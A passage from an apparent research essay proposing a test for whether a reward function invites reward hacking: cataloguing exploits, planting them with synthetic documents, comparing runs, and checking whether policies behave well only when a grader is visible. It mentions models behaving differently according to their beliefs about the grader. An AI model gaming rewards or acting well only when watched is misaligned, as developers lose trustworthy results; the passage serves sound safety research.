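More than one policy can also produce good behaviour in the training environment, as the coin-collecting agent showed. The same problem may arise when a language model's beliefs about the grader vary, since late checkpoints of o3 behaved very differently depending on what they believed it rewarded.

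### A test that uses both standards

A better test could start, as under the optimum standard, by looking for behaviours that would score higher than honest work. Developers can write exploits by hand, ask a capable model to suggest some, or generate many outputs and read those with the highest scores. For each exploit, they would record its proxy reward, a careful human judgement of its true reward, and its probability under the initial policy. A language model can calculate the probability of any given text, so developers can measure this even for an exploit that the policy has never written. The probability of one text is only a lower bound on the probability of the exploit, because the same exploit can be written in many slightly different ways.

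The list helps developers decide what to look for and fix first. For the trash-collecting robot, hiding trash under the sofa would rank above pressing the button because it is more probable, even though pressing the button has the higher reward.

The developers would then train policies while varying whatever they might later change, especially the initial policy and the algorithm. Two initial policies, two algorithms and 11 repeats of each combination make 44 runs. Testing different training lengths doesn't require separate runs, because saved checkpoints show what a shorter run would have produced. Some runs should continue well past the planned length. Few developers could afford 44 full runs of a large model, so most would have to accept a less certain answer from smaller models or fewer repeats.

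They can also test a rare exploit by making it common. Before reinforcement learning begins, they could use synthetic documents to teach the model about each exploit on the list, as Golechha and colleagues and MacDiarmid and colleagues did. This partly imitates a stronger initial policy that finds the exploit by itself. It also saves a lot of time, because a common exploit spreads much faster during training than a rare one.

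Planting an exploit can itself make a model misbehave, as it did with some of Golechha and colleagues' models. The developers would therefore need a comparison, such as training the same altered model on a version of the reward with the loophole closed. If the exploit becomes more common under the original reward and disappears under the corrected one, the loophole is very probably the cause.

A planted exploit that becomes rarer is harder to interpret. If it scores below the policy's average reward, training tends to keep suppressing it, at least while the reward stays the same. If it scores above honest work, the fall may be temporary, as it was for the best output in the three-output example based on Shang and colleagues' rewards. The scores on the list show which case applies, but the trained policies alone don't.

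Developers should judge the policies with something other than the reward they trained on, because an exploit scores well on the reward it exploits. Razin et al. and Shang et al. could use ArmoRM because they had defined it as the true reward. In practice, developers need human reviewers, hidden tests or a separately built evaluator. They should measure the rate of each listed exploit at every checkpoint and read the highest-scoring outputs to find exploits missing from the list.

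Evaluators should also test the policies in situations where things that always occurred together in training no longer do. For a coding model, this could mean tasks where the visible tests are wrong, or where the user asks for something the tests don't check. Some tasks should have no visible grader. If a policy helps the user only when a grader is visible, its good results during training don't support using the reward elsewhere.

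Suppose a reward produces honest policies in all the ordinary runs, but an exploit spreads in every run where the developers plant it. They could reasonably use the reward with the initial policies they tested, for no longer than the training they tested, while monitoring for the exploit. They should close the loophole before switching to a stronger initial policy, because the exploit will probably spread if that policy finds it.
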